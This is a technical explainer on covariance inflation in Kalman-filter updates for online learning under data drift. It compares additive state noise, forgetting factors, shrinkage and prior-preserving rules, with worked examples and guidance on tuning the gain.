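# Forgetting in online learning when the data drift: covariance inflation in Kalman-filter updates

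## How a Kalman update weighs past against new data

Online learning fits a statistical model to data that arrive one observation at a time. An online learner predicts the next outcome, then adjusts its parameters once the outcome is known, usually without storing the observation. Ordinary training instead makes many passes over a fixed data set.

The distribution of data often changes while the learner is running. For example, fraudsters abandon a trick that banks have learned to block, or a lockdown changes a city's demand for electricity within days. Such data are called non-stationary, and the change is called drift. Drift can be gradual or sudden. Chang, Durán-Martín and colleagues (2023) point out in *Low-Rank Extended Kalman Filtering for Online Learning of Neural Networks* that the learner usually gets no notice of it.

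After a change, old observations describe conditions that no longer hold. A learner adapts slowly if it keeps giving them full weight, but follows random errors if it drops them too fast. The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, handles this trade-off through a single quantity, the uncertainty of its estimate. Increasing that uncertainty between observations, which is called covariance inflation, gives past data less weight and the next observation more.

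### One unknown number

The simplest case has one unknown number and a new, noisy reading of it at every step. The newest reading, y, equals the true value plus a random error whose variance, r, is called the observation noise. The true value may also move between readings, and the state noise, q, is the variance that the model assumes for this movement. The learner keeps an estimate, m, and a variance, P, which measures how far m is likely to be from the true value. P is called the covariance because it becomes a matrix when there are several unknowns. The innovation, y − m, is the newest reading minus the learner's prediction just before seeing it.

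Each reading then sets off four steps:

1. Inflate the covariance from P to P + q, since the true value may have moved.
2. Compute the Kalman gain, K = (P + q) / (P + q + r), a number between 0 and 1.
3. Move the estimate by the gain times the innovation, so that m becomes m + K(y − m).
4. Shrink the covariance by the factor 1 − K, so that the new P is (1 − K)(P + q).

A Kalman update averages the old estimate, which has variance P + q, with the new reading, which has variance r. It weights each by the inverse of its variance, so the more reliable one counts for more, and the reading's share of the total weight is the gain K. Duran-Martin's doctoral thesis, *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025), derives the same update by multiplying two bell curves, one for the old estimate and one for the reading.

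The new P in step 4 simplifies to K × r. The average of n readings of a constant has variance r/n, so an estimate with covariance P is as precise as an average of r/P readings. For example, r = 1 and P = 0.1 correspond to ten readings.

*Two-Layer Linear Auto-Regressive Models Estimate Latent States* (2026) restates the classical result that the Kalman filter is the best linear filter when the dynamics are known, and the best filter of any kind if the noise is also Gaussian. On a real stream, however, nobody knows q, and the true value seldom moves in the small independent steps that q describes. In practice q is largely a tuning parameter, and Duran-Martin notes that engineers have long raised it to compensate for errors that the model leaves out.

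### Without inflation the learner averages everything

If q is zero and the learner starts with no knowledge, meaning a flat prior with infinite covariance, the first gain is 1. The estimate then equals the first reading, and P becomes r. Each later reading adds the same amount of evidence, so after t readings P is r/t, and the gain on the t-th reading is 1/t.

Step 3 now adds the innovation divided by t to the old estimate, which is the textbook formula for a running mean. Without state noise, the filter's estimate is therefore an equally weighted average of every reading so far. This is exactly right if the true value never changes, but it also means that new readings eventually barely change the estimate. After 10,000 readings, an innovation of 1 shifts it by 0.0001.

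The same decay occurs in filters with many parameters. Ollivier (2017), in *Online Natural Gradient as a Kalman Filter*, shows that without state noise both the covariance and the size of each parameter change fall like 1/t, and considers that rate often too slow in practice, especially when the learner starts far from a good solution. Sometimes, though, the designer wants a falling gain. *FILT3R* (2026), a method for reconstructing 3D scenes from a stream of images, runs the scalar recursion separately on each element of its internal state, so the state becomes an average over an ever longer history as confidence accumulates. CUT3R, another system for the same task, overwrites its state at each step, which corresponds to a gain of 1 and no memory in the filter's sense.

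### With inflation the gain settles

With q back in the model, inflation removes evidence at every step, and it removes more from a learner that has more. When r = 1 and q = 0.01, inflation raises a P of 1 to 1.01, so a learner with one reading's worth of evidence loses about one percent of it. It raises a P of 0.01 to 0.02, so a learner with 100 readings' worth loses half. At some P between these two, inflation removes exactly the one reading's worth that each update adds, and from then on the covariance after each update stays the same.

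Setting the new P equal to the old one gives the quadratic equation rK² + qK − q = 0, whose positive solution is

K = [−q + √(q² + 4qr)] / (2r).

Donker van Heel and Shephard (2025), in *Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family*, give this formula with r set to 1, which loses no generality because only the ratio q/r matters. When this ratio is small, K is close to √(q/r), so doubling the gain requires roughly quadrupling the state noise. Under standard conditions, the gain converges to its fixed value exponentially fast, according to *Two-Layer Linear Auto-Regressive Models Estimate Latent States*.

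Once the gain K is constant, step 3 multiplies the existing estimate by 1 − K and adds K times the new reading. A reading therefore has weight K when it enters and **K(1 − K)^k** after k more steps. Over an infinite past these weights add up to one, and the estimate is exactly an exponentially weighted moving average, which forecasters have used since the 1950s. *Causal adaptive intensity estimation for non-stationary point processes* (2026) states this equivalence as a lemma and converts the gain into a time scale of −1/ln(1 − K) observation intervals, over which the weights fall by a factor of about 2.7.

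At each step, the filter multiplies the weight of all past evidence by the forgetting factor λ, a number between 0 and 1 that equals 1 − K here. The memory length, 1/(1 − λ) or here 1/K, is roughly the number of recent observations the estimate rests on. Some filters start from λ and divide P by it instead of adding q. *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation* (2026) explains that this amounts to an implicit state noise.

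### A worked example: r = 1, q = 0.01

With these values, the readings scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 1, and the model assumes that the truth moves by about 0.1 between readings. The formula gives K = 0.095. Duran-Martin applies a filter with the same two values to log-returns of the Dow Jones index and compares it with a moving average that has a fixed weight of 0.095. The two behave alike except at outliers. They match only if 0.01 is a variance. Entering it as a standard deviation gives q = 0.0001, a gain of about 0.01 and a memory ten times as long, so it is worth checking which of the two the software expects.

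The remaining figures for this example are calculated directly from the recursion, not taken from a publication. Starting from a flat prior, the gain is 1 at the first reading, 0.50 at the second, 0.21 at the fifth, 0.13 at the tenth and 0.099 at the twentieth. From about the fortieth reading, it stays at 0.095. The covariance also settles at 0.095, which is equivalent to 10.5 readings. Each inflation reduces this to 9.5 readings, and the next reading brings it back to 10.5. The forgetting factor is 0.905 and the memory length is 10.5. The newest reading has a weight of 0.095, a reading ten steps old has 0.035, and one twenty steps old has 0.013. The last twenty readings together have about 86 percent of the total weight.

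Donker van Heel and Shephard find that during the warm-up, before the gain settles, the filter gives the newest reading less weight than an exponentially weighted moving average whose weights are rescaled to sum to one from the start. The gap is widest and lasts longest when q is small. In the example, the tenth reading gets a weight of 0.13 from the filter and 0.15 from the rescaled average.

In this example, the true value is 0 for 100 readings and then jumps to 1. The table shows how far each learner's estimate is below the new value, averaged over the noise.

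| Readings since the jump | No forgetting (q = 0) | Inflated filter (q = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.50 | under 0.001 |

Twenty readings after the jump, the averaging learner's estimate is the mean of 100 readings around 0 and 20 around 1, which is 20/120, or 0.17. Its error is therefore 0.83, while the inflated filter's is (1 − K)^20, or 0.14. The gap grows with the number of readings before the jump. If the jump had come after 1,000 readings, the averaging learner would still be off by 0.98 twenty readings later, and the inflated filter by the same 0.14.

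The inflated filter recovers from the jump without detecting it. Steps 1, 2 and 4 do not use the outcome y, so the paths of the covariance and the gain depend only on q, r and the starting value. Right after the jump, the squared error is about 1, but the stated covariance is still 0.095. The filter recovers at a rate set in advance by q, and would recover no faster from a jump of 10.

Forgetting makes the estimate less accurate when the truth stays constant. The variance of the inflated filter's estimate is then r times the sum of its squared weights, which comes to rK/(2 − K), or 0.05 here, for a typical error of 0.22. Averaging all the readings gives the same variance after twenty readings and 0.01 after a hundred, and that variance keeps falling toward zero, while the inflated filter's stays at 0.05.

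Which learner has the lower total error depends on how often the true value jumps. Summed over all later readings, one jump adds about 100 to the squared error of the averaging learner and 5.5 to that of the inflated filter. The inflated filter's extra noise adds 0.05 per reading, so it takes roughly two thousand readings without a jump to cancel that advantage. If jumps of this size come more often than that, forgetting at this rate gives less error than not forgetting, though another value of K might do better still.

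### Several parameters

Most models have more than one parameter, and the standard case is linear regression. The learner receives a feature vector x, say yesterday's electricity demand and today's temperature, and predicts the outcome as a weighted sum of the features, xᵀm. Here m is the vector of estimated weights. P is now a matrix with the variance of each weight on its diagonal and the covariances between weights off it. The state noise is a matrix Q, most simply q times the identity matrix I. The four steps keep their order:

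1. Inflate the covariance from P to P + Q.
2. Compute the gain, K = (P + Q)x / (xᵀ(P + Q)x + r).
3. Update the weights, so that m becomes m + K(y − xᵀm).
4. Shrink the covariance to (I − Kxᵀ)(P + Q).

With a single feature that always equals 1, these formulas reduce to the scalar ones. The gain is now a vector that turns one innovation into a change for every weight, and the covariance determines how large each change is relative to the others. Suppose that after inflation two uncorrelated weights have variances 0.1 and 0.9, that both features equal 1 and that r = 1. The gain is then (0.05, 0.45), so the less certain weight changes nine times as much. After the update, the variances are 0.095 and 0.495, and the covariance between the weights is −0.045. It is negative because the observation gave information only about their sum, so if one estimate is too high, the other is probably too low.

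With Q = 0, the vector filter, like the scalar one, weighs all data equally. Duran-Martin notes that although the filter processes the data one at a time, its final estimate equals that of ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) fitted to the whole data set at once.

The thesis also tests several values of q on drifting data, a stream of 300 observations from a quadratic curve whose three coefficients can jump at random to new values between −3 and 3. When q is near zero, the filter adapts little, and when q is very large, it forgets quickly and tends to overreact to noise. This is the same trade-off as in the scalar case, but here the jumps violate the filter's assumption that the coefficients drift gradually.

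A single q for all weights is a crude summary of drift. In the regression above, it adds the same variance to the weight of a feature that never drifts as to the weight of one that drifts constantly. *FraudFox* (2026), which describes a fraud-detection system, also treats forgetting as an increase in the covariance that makes the update rely more on the latest observations, but it objects that state noise is hard to estimate and hard to compress into one number.

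### Models that are not linear

Logistic models, which predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and neural networks are not linear in their parameters. At each step, the extended Kalman filter makes its prediction with the full model, then replaces the model with its tangent at the current estimate. The derivatives of the prediction with respect to each parameter take the place of x in the formulas for K and P. For the logistic model, Ollivier's version of the filter uses y − p as the innovation, where p is the predicted probability, and p(1 − p) as the observation noise. The derivatives are p(1 − p)x, so each observation adds p(1 − p)xxᵀ to the inverse of the covariance. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so an observation about which the model was already nearly certain hardly shrinks the covariance. The update is approximate because the tangent is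 accurate only near the current estimate. Unlike in the linear case, the covariance depends on past outcomes, because they move the estimate, which determines p.

Ollivier proves that the extended Kalman update is a gradient step on the loss of the newest observation, with the covariance matrix as the learning rate. Without state noise the learning rate decays like 1/t, and a constant forgetting factor corresponds to a constant learning rate. Chang and colleagues use q > 0 in neural networks to preserve "plasticity", the ability to keep adapting. They add that q = 0 can also work well on changing data, so the scalar learner's failure without inflation does not prove that every network needs it.

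### Deliberate and catastrophic forgetting

Machine-learning researchers also use the word "forgetting" for a defect. Catastrophic forgetting happens when learning a new task makes a neural network lose its skill at an old one that its users still need. Researchers in continual learning try to prevent this. Duran-Martin describes their goal as a model that performs consistently on past and future data.

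Covariance inflation serves another goal, predicting the next observation. The natural measure of this is the one-step-ahead loss, which is the loss on each observation before the learner trains on it. Skill on data that never return doesn't improve this loss, so Chang and colleagues set catastrophic forgetting aside. They care more about accurate forecasts than about past conditions that the learner may not meet again.

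Forgetting old data is a disadvantage when old conditions return. If the true value in the worked example goes back to 0 after a few hundred readings at 1, the inflated filter has kept almost nothing from the first 100 readings. Its error starts at 1 and again takes twenty readings to fall to 0.14, as it will at every later switch. If the switches follow something observable, such as the season, adding that to the feature vector works better, because the relation between season and outcome can stay fixed while the outcome itself changes.

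## Choosing how to inflate the covariance

The worked example adds a constant q to the covariance before each reading. Other filters divide the covariance by a constant, or add q and also pull the estimate back toward a starting value. With one parameter and a steady supply of readings, these methods soon behave almost the same. They differ at the start of a stream, during gaps in the data and in models with several parameters.

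### Adding state noise

Additive inflation replaces P with P + Q. The formula follows from modeling the parameters as a random walk, in which they change between observations by a random step with mean zero and covariance Q, independent of earlier steps. The covariances of independent quantities add, so the covariance of the parameters grows from P to P + Q. The estimate m doesn't change because the step has mean zero.

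The main advantage of additive inflation is that Q has a separate entry for each parameter. In a model of electricity demand, an operator may know that the effect of temperature hardly changes from month to month while the base load drifts. The operator can then set the state noise near zero for the temperature weight and higher for the base load. Additive inflation also keeps the covariance before each update from falling below Q, so the filter keeps learning even when P has become far too small.

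The drawback is that q depends on the units of the features. If we measure yesterday's demand in gigawatts instead of megawatts, the feature becomes a thousand times smaller, its weight a thousand times larger, and the variance of that weight a million times larger. The predictions stay the same only if q for that weight also becomes a million times larger. A value of q copied from another project therefore means little unless the features are on the same scale.

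A random walk also has no tendency to return to its usual range. With q = 0.01, the model allows for a typical movement of 1 after 100 steps and 10 after 10,000 steps, even if the true value has never been observed outside −2 to 2. This does no harm while readings arrive, since they constrain the estimate, but P keeps growing during a long gap.

### Dividing by a forgetting factor

Multiplicative inflation replaces P with P/λ. It needs no model of how the parameters move. The assumption is about the data instead: every past observation loses the same fraction of its value at each step. Dividing P by λ gives exactly the least-squares fit in which an observation's weight decays exponentially with its age. To see why, take the weighted sum of squared errors after t observations,

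J_t(θ) = Σ λ^(t−i) (y_i − x_iᵀθ)² / r,

where θ stands for any candidate set of parameters and the sum runs over the observations i = 1 to t. Getting from one step to the next takes four moves:

1. When observation t arrives, every old term picks up another factor of λ and one new term joins the sum, so J_t(θ) = λJ_{t−1}(θ) + (y_t − x_tᵀθ)²/r.
2. The old sum J_{t−1} is a quadratic bowl. Its lowest point is the current estimate m, and its curvature is P⁻¹, so up to a constant it equals (θ − m)ᵀP⁻¹(θ − m).
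3. Multiplying the bowl by λ leaves the lowest point where it was but makes the sides flatter. P⁻¹ becomes λP⁻¹, which means that P becomes P/λ.
4. Adding the new squared error is the ordinary Kalman update, starting from m and P/λ.

The new inverse covariance is therefore λP⁻¹ + xxᵀ/r. *Generalized Forgetting Recursive Least Squares* (2023) gives the same recursion with r = 1. Its weighted sum also includes a penalty on the distance from the starting estimate, which acts as the prior. Dividing the covariance by λ shrinks the weight on this penalty at the same rate as the weights on old data. With λ = 0.905, less than 0.01% of the penalty's weight remains after 100 observations.

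In the scalar case all the features equal 1, and from a flat prior the weights after t readings sum to 1 + λ + … + λ^(t−1), or (1 − λ^t)/(1 − λ). The newest reading has a weight of 1 in that sum, so its share is

K = (1 − λ)/(1 − λ^t).

As t grows, λ^t vanishes and the gain settles at K = 1 − λ.

Since λ is a pure fraction, rescaling a feature doesn't change its meaning. Once the prior has faded, r affects only the stated covariance and not the estimate, because r divides every term of the sum equally and so doesn't move the minimum. A practitioner can therefore set up the filter by choosing one number, the memory length 1/(1 − λ). *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation* builds its forecasts on filters of this kind, with a further inflation on the scale of 10⁻⁸ that only keeps the arithmetic stable.

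### Converting between q and λ

In the steady state, the scalar covariance after each update is Kr, which for the multiplicative filter is (1 − λ)r. The two filters then have the same gain if they inflate this covariance by the same amount, so P + q must equal P/λ. Solving for q gives P(1 − λ)/λ, and inserting P = (1 − λ)r gives

**q = (1 − λ)² r / λ.**

In the running example λ is 0.905 and r is 1, so q = 0.095² / 0.905 = 0.00997. Using λ to four digits, 0.9049, gives the correct value, 0.0100.

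The formula is easier to use when written in terms of the memory length h: q/r = 1/(h(h − 1)). For long memories this is close to 1/h², so doubling h reduces the required q to about a quarter.

| Memory length h | λ | q/r |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.011 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.0026 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.00010 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.0000010 |

The conversion between q and λ holds only for the r used to compute it. If a sensor deteriorates and the operator raises r from 1 to 4 to match, a filter with q fixed at 0.01 lengthens its memory from 10.5 to 20.5 readings, while a filter with λ fixed at 0.905 stays at 10.5. If the true value moves no faster than before, the longer memory is better, because noisier readings need more averaging. An operator who uses λ has to raise it by hand to get the longer memory.

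Published symbols also vary. *Hedging Memory Horizons* uses γ for the forgetting factor, and some engineers use λ for the factor that multiplies P. That multiplier is above 1 and is the reciprocal of the λ used here.

### Where the two forms part ways

Before they reach steady state, the two filters forget at different rates. Adding q = 0.01 increases a covariance P of 1 by only 1 percent but doubles a P of 0.01, whereas dividing by 0.905 increases both by 10.5 percent. The multiplicative filter therefore forgets much more than the additive one when P is large and much less when P is small.

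From a flat prior, this gives the multiplicative filter higher gains during warm-up. At the fifth reading, the two recursions give it a gain of 0.24, compared with 0.21 for the additive filter. The multiplicative filter is the rescaled moving average that Donker van Heel and Shephard compare with the Kalman filter. It also takes about twice as long to settle, because near the steady state the distance of its covariance from the final value is multiplied by λ at each step, compared with λ² for the additive filter.

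Additive and multiplicative inflation differ more when someone switches on forgetting in a filter that has run without it. Suppose the filter has averaged 100 readings, so that P = 0.01 and the newest reading has a weight of one percent. Ten readings after the switch, the additive filter with q = 0.01 has a gain of 0.077, close to its final value of 0.095. The multiplicative filter with λ = 0.905 has reached only 0.023, because it discounts the evidence from those 100 readings by only about ten percent a step. Adding a forgetting factor to a long-trained model therefore brings this delay unless someone resets P by hand.

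With several parameters, the two forms also distribute the added uncertainty differently. Dividing P by λ is the same as adding state noise Q = P(1 − λ)/λ, which is proportional to the current covariance. Suppose two uncorrelated weights have variances of 0.1 and 0.9. Additive inflation with q = 0.01 adds 0.01 to each. Dividing by λ = 0.905 adds 0.0105 to the smaller variance and 0.0945 to the larger, so the weight that the data have constrained least receives nine times as much new uncertainty. *Generalized Forgetting Recursive Least Squares* describes this in terms of the inverse covariance. Exponential forgetting subtracts (1 − λ)P⁻¹ from it, which removes the same fraction of the evidence in every direction.

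Dividing P by λ adds more variance to poorly measured parameters than to well measured ones, as if poor measurement made a parameter drift faster. If a feature appears rarely, its weight has a large variance, and each division enlarges it further. In directions where no data arrive, P grows without bound, which is called windup. Additive inflation makes the better assumption here, since the size of a parameter's drift should not depend on how often it has been observed.

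The comparison is less one-sided when the features differ in scale. A feature whose mean square is s provides information at a rate of s/r per observation, so its weight behaves like the scalar example with an observation noise of r/s. With r = 1 and q = 0.01, a feature with s = 1 gets a memory of 10.5 observations, but one with s = 0.01 gets a memory of about 100. Setting a single q for all weights therefore gives them very different memories, which the user probably didn't intend, while a single λ gives them about the same memory. Rescaling the features to a mean square of 1 removes most of this problem and should be done before tuning q.

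### Shrinking toward a prior mean

Shrinkage multiplies the estimate by a factor γ slightly below 1 and replaces P with γ²P + q. It assumes the parameter follows a random walk but moves a fraction 1 − γ of the way back to zero, or to a chosen prior mean, before each random step. Moving back multiplies the variance by γ², and the random step adds q. Setting γ = 1 gives additive inflation.

Pulling the parameter toward zero, with γ below 1, keeps its variance finite. Without data, the variance V becomes γ²V + q at each step and stops changing when V = q/(1 − γ²). *Bayesian Extensions of Kernel Least Mean Squares* (2013) derives this limit for an online method that represents a nonlinear function by weights on earlier inputs. The method includes the pull toward zero so that older observations lose influence. In the paper's comparisons, versions without forgetting tracked changes less well. Chang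 and colleagues allow γ below 1 in neural networks because it keeps the variance finite.

The update can be rewritten as γ²P + q = V + γ²(P − V), so each step moves the covariance a little closer to V, whether it starts above or below. Shrinkage therefore inflates P only while P is below V, that is, while the learner has more evidence than the prior alone would give. Instead of guessing q directly, a designer can choose γ and a plausible long-run variance V for the parameter, then set q = (1 − γ²)V. Chang and colleagues impose this condition in one version of their method and note that diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, use the same variance-preserving process.

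In the running example, with a prior mean of 0, V = 1 and q = 0.01, γ² must be 0.99, so γ is 0.995. The gain settles at 1/11, or 0.091, slightly below the pure random walk's 0.095. Over a gap of 1,000 missed readings, P grows from 0.095 to about 10.1 under the random walk. With shrinkage, P levels off at 1, and the estimate returns to the prior mean.

Shrinkage biases the estimate toward the prior mean. In this example, a constant true value of 1 produces an average estimate of 0.95, because every step pulls the estimate toward zero and the readings only partly undo the pull. This bias of about 0.05 is smaller than the typical random error of 0.21, but it grows with the distance from the prior mean. If the true value were 10, the estimate would be too low by almost 0.5 on average. Shrinkage suits parameters that return to a known normal level, but it works poorly when the prior mean is an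 arbitrary zero.

### Forgetting the data but keeping the prior

Dividing the covariance by λ discards the prior, while shrinkage keeps the prior but pulls the estimate toward it. Chang and colleagues derive three rules that separate these effects. Their rules use an inflation rate, which is converted to λ in the formulas here.

They start from Bayes' rule in logarithms, where the log posterior equals the log prior plus the log likelihood of each observation, up to a constant. "Bayesian inflation" discounts only the likelihoods, by a factor of λ for each step of age. Each step forward then multiplies the whole log posterior by λ and adds back (1 − λ) times the log prior, which keeps the prior at full weight. With Gaussian distributions and prior covariance P₀, the inverse covariance P⁻¹ becomes λP⁻¹ + (1 − λ)P₀⁻¹, and the estimate moves slightly toward the prior mean. "Simple inflation" only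 multiplies the log posterior by λ, which divides P by λ, the rule that Ollivier and others use. "Hybrid inflation" takes the covariance from the Bayesian rule but leaves the estimate unchanged.

In the running example, with λ = 0.905, no state noise, and a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, the three rules settle as follows. The figures come from the formulas, not from the paper's experiments.

| Rule | Weight of the newest reading | Average estimate if the true value is 1 | If readings stop |
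|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.087 | 0.91 | Estimate returns to 0, P returns to 1 |
| Simple | 0.095 | 1.00 | Estimate stays, P grows without limit |
| Hybrid | 0.087 | 1.00 | Estimate stays, P returns to 1 |

Under the Bayesian rule, the discounted data count as 10.5 readings and the prior always counts as one more, which explains the average of 0.91. For most online learners, the hybrid rule is the most attractive of the three because it bounds P as a proper prior does, but without biasing the estimate when the true value is constant. Chang and colleagues suggest that it may also be preferable for neural networks, where the prior mean is a random draw of initial weights and there is no reason to pull the network back to it.

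Chang and colleagues also identify the hybrid rule as a special case of regularized forgetting, a broader framework that Kulhavý and Zarrop first set out in *On a General Concept of Forgetting*, a 1992 research report published as a journal article in 1993. Kulhavý and Zarrop reach it from uncertainty about how the system changes, whereas Chang and colleagues reach it by giving old observations less weight.

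The reasoning behind this kind of forgetting is easiest to follow in a later paper by Kárný, in *Optimized Geometric Pooling of Probabilities for Information Fusion and Forgetting*. After each update, there are two hypotheses. Perhaps the parameter has not changed, in which case the current posterior is the right description. Or perhaps it has, and some alternative distribution describes it better. The learner combines the two in a weighted geometric mean,

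new distribution ∝ (posterior)^λ × (alternative)^(1−λ),

so λ is the weight on the hypothesis of no change. Kárný takes the original prior as the alternative, which engineers call stabilized forgetting. It flattens the posterior as exponential forgetting does, and then returns the forgotten part of the prior. Kárný considers this important when the incoming data carry no information.

All three rules of Chang and colleagues fit this formula, with different alternatives. A completely flat alternative gives simple inflation, since it contributes only a constant factor. The prior itself gives Bayesian inflation. A bell curve with the prior's variance, centered on the current estimate, gives the hybrid rule. Choosing a rule therefore means choosing what the learner should fall back on if the parameter has changed. Simple inflation falls back on complete ignorance, although the designer usually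 knows something about the parameter.

The practical effect of this choice is less clear. Chang and colleagues found that all three rules made a negligible difference in a neural-network test, and they describe the derivation as of "historical interest". But the test used images whose distribution did not change, so it shows little about how the rules perform when the data drift.

### Inflation as a repair for an overconfident filter

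Engineers also inflate the covariance when the data don't drift. A filter's computed covariance is supposed to match its real squared error, but in many applications it is too small. The gain is then too low, and the filter corrects itself too slowly or diverges from the truth. Chang and colleagues introduce their three rules for this purpose, to compensate for approximations such as linearizing a network.

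Weather forecasting relies heavily on this kind of repair. Luo (2009), in *Recursive Bayesian Filters for Data Assimilation*, explains that a global forecasting model has millions of state variables, and gives ten million as the order of magnitude for a British one. With ten million variables, the full covariance matrix would have 10¹⁴ entries. Forecasters typically correct the model's state with new observations every six hours. The ensemble Kalman filter avoids storing the full matrix by running a modest number of forecasts, often far fewer than there are variables, from slightly different starting states and using their spread as the covariance. Before each update, the operator typically multiplies this covariance by a factor such as 1.05, which means moving every forecast about 2.5 percent further from the ensemble mean.

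Jiang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *CAR-EnKF*, question how well founded this is when the measurements are linear in the state. In that case, if the forecast mean and covariance are exact, the predicted mean and covariance of the measurement are exact too, and the update introduces no error to correct. An ensemble drawn at random from the true distribution also has the right covariance on average before any update, so multiplying by 1.05 makes it wrong. They therefore call inflation for linear measurements a "pragmatic robustness device" and deny that it is mathematically necessary.

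The argument leaves out that a small ensemble can make the filter underestimate its error, even when the measurement is linear and the ensemble unbiased. Suppose the true forecast variance is 1 and r = 1. An exact filter would have a gain of 0.5 and a variance of 0.5 after the update. Now suppose the ensemble gives a forecast variance of 0.5 half the time and 1.5 the other half, which is correct on average. The filter then computes a variance of 0.33 or 0.60 after the update, 0.47 on average. Its real squared error is 0.56 or 0.52, 0.54 on average, because neither gain is 0.5. The computed variance is therefore about 13 percent too low. Multiplying the forecast variance by about 1.36 before the update would make the two averages equal. When the ensemble is small, the case for inflating under linear measurements is thus somewhat stronger than Jiang and colleagues allow, but it weakens as the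 ensemble grows.

For nonlinear measurements, they agree that the conventional update is overconfident, but consider a constant inflation factor a poor remedy. The filter computes the relation between state and measurement around the forecast, and the update then moves the estimate to a place where that relation may no longer hold. They recompute the covariance at the new estimate and add a correction that grows with the curvature of the measurement and vanishes when the measurement is linear. One test uses a 40-variable stand-in for the atmosphere, an ensemble of 50 forecasts, and measurements of only the squares of every other variable. Inflation factors of 1.0, 1.05 and 1.1 gave almost the same error in the standard filter, while the full method reduced the error by more than 99 percent. In a robot-navigation test, the full method reduced the error by about 50 percent, and the three factors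 again made little difference. The comparison doesn't include factors above 1.1, but it is good evidence that a small constant factor can't make up for a badly wrong measurement model.

Correlated errors also make P too small. A Kalman update treats every observation as new evidence, so if the same reading enters twice, the computed variance falls as if the second copy added information. *Monocular Navigation Relative to Unknown Spacecraft Using a Transformer-Aided Kalman Filter* (Francesch Huc and D'Amico, 2026) describes a filter with a milder version of this problem. The filter estimates the position and rotation of an unfamiliar satellite from single-camera images, using points tracked across several images and a neural network's estimates of the motion between images. The errors of these measurements are correlated with each other and over time, but the filter treats them as independent.

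Their remedy is to multiply the part of the covariance that describes the orbit by 1.006 at every step. The part that describes the target's rotation stays as it is, and the covariances between the two parts grow by the square root of 1.006, which keeps the correlations unchanged. They then removed this inflation and reran the filter in 200 simulated approaches to ten satellites:

- The median orbit error stayed at 0.9 percent of the distance to the target.
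- The error in the worst cases, measured at the 95th percentile, rose from 1.8 to 2.4 percent.
- The ratio of the real squared error to the stated variance, which should be 1, rose from 2.1 to 6.6.

Inflation hardly changed the typical estimate here. It mainly made the stated uncertainty match the actual errors better and reduced the errors in the bad cases, and both matter when deciding whether a spacecraft can safely come closer. Some overconfidence remained, since a ratio of 2.1 means that the actual squared errors are about twice what the filter predicts.

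Inflating the covariance by a factor has the same effect whatever the reason for it, so inflating to correct overconfidence also shortens the filter's memory. For a constant quantity, a factor of 1.006 corresponds to λ = 0.994 and a memory of 168 observations, or 14 minutes at the camera's rate of one image every five seconds. A factor of 1.05 shortens the memory to 21 updates. If the parameters are constant, this discards useful data, and where the cause of the overconfidence is known, correcting it directly discards less. The block-by-block scaling of Francesch Huc and D'Amico confines the loss to the parameters that need the correction. It works just as well for drift, because each group of parameters can have its own λ. Some methods leave P alone and scale the gain instead, which makes the estimate adapt faster without changing the stated uncertainty.

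### Which form to use

For a single parameter with regular readings, additive and multiplicative inflation are interchangeable after the conversion, and λ is easier to interpret. With several parameters, additive inflation on rescaled features is the safer default, because the uncertainty it adds doesn't depend on which features appeared recently.

| Form | Assumption | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|
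| Additive: P + Q | Parameters take independent random steps of a known typical size | Several parameters on comparable scales, known differences in drift, or features that appear irregularly |
| Multiplicative: P/λ | All past evidence loses value at the same rate | One parameter, or features that all vary steadily; r unknown; a single unit-free setting wanted |
| Multiplicative by block: a separate λ for each group | Evidence about some parameters ages faster, or the filter is overconfident about them | Drift or correlated errors that affect only part of the model |
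| Shrinkage: γm and γ²P + q | Parameters wander around a normal level | A meaningful prior mean and long gaps in the data |
| Bayesian: discount the likelihood only | Data go out of date, the prior does not | A prior based on real knowledge, such as an earlier study |
| Hybrid: restore the prior's variance, keep the mean | The parameter may have changed, but the current estimate is still the best guess | An arbitrary prior mean, or features that may disappear for long periods |

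## Choosing how much to forget, and checking the choice

With one parameter, the state noise q and the forgetting factor λ are two ways of writing the same setting, so we only have to choose one number, either the gain K or its reciprocal, the memory length. We can calculate the best value if we know how fast the true parameter drifts. Practitioners rarely know this, so they have to rely on worst-case bounds, which show how the best memory length changes with the problem, and on tuning with past data.

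### The error of a fixed gain

Suppose the true value follows a random walk with state noise q, and the filter uses the same gain K at every step. Just before a reading arrives, the variance of the estimate's error has grown by q, because the truth has moved. The update multiplies this inherited error by 1 − K and adds K times the error of the new reading. The two errors are independent, so their variances add, and the error variance after the update is

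(1 − K)² × (old error variance + q) + K²r.

After many steps the old and new variances are equal. Solving for this common value gives

**error variance = [(1 − K)²q + K²r] / [K(2 − K)].**

The lag term, which contains q, arises because the true value keeps changing while the estimate still relies on older readings. The noise term, which contains r, comes from random errors in the readings. For small K, the lag term is about q/(2K) and the noise term is about Kr/2, so halving the gain doubles the lag term and halves the noise term. The table gives the formula's values for the running example, with r = 1 and q = 0.01.

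| Gain K | Memory length | Lag term | Noise term | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.493 | 0.005 | 0.498 |
| 0.03 | 33 | 0.159 | 0.015 | 0.174 |
| 0.095 | 10.5 | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.095 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.018 | 0.111 | 0.129 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.003 | 0.333 | 0.337 |

Setting the derivative of the formula with respect to K to zero gives K²r = (1 − K)q, the quadratic equation for the steady-state Kalman gain. So on a random walk with known q and r, no other fixed gain has a lower error than this one. Its error variance is Kr, or 0.095, which is also the covariance that the filter computes.

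The error variance is fairly flat near its minimum. Doubling the gain to 0.19 or halving it to 0.048 raises the variance by about 30 percent. The gain grows roughly with the square root of q, so these changes correspond to setting q about four times too high or too low. The order of magnitude of q therefore matters much more than its exact value.

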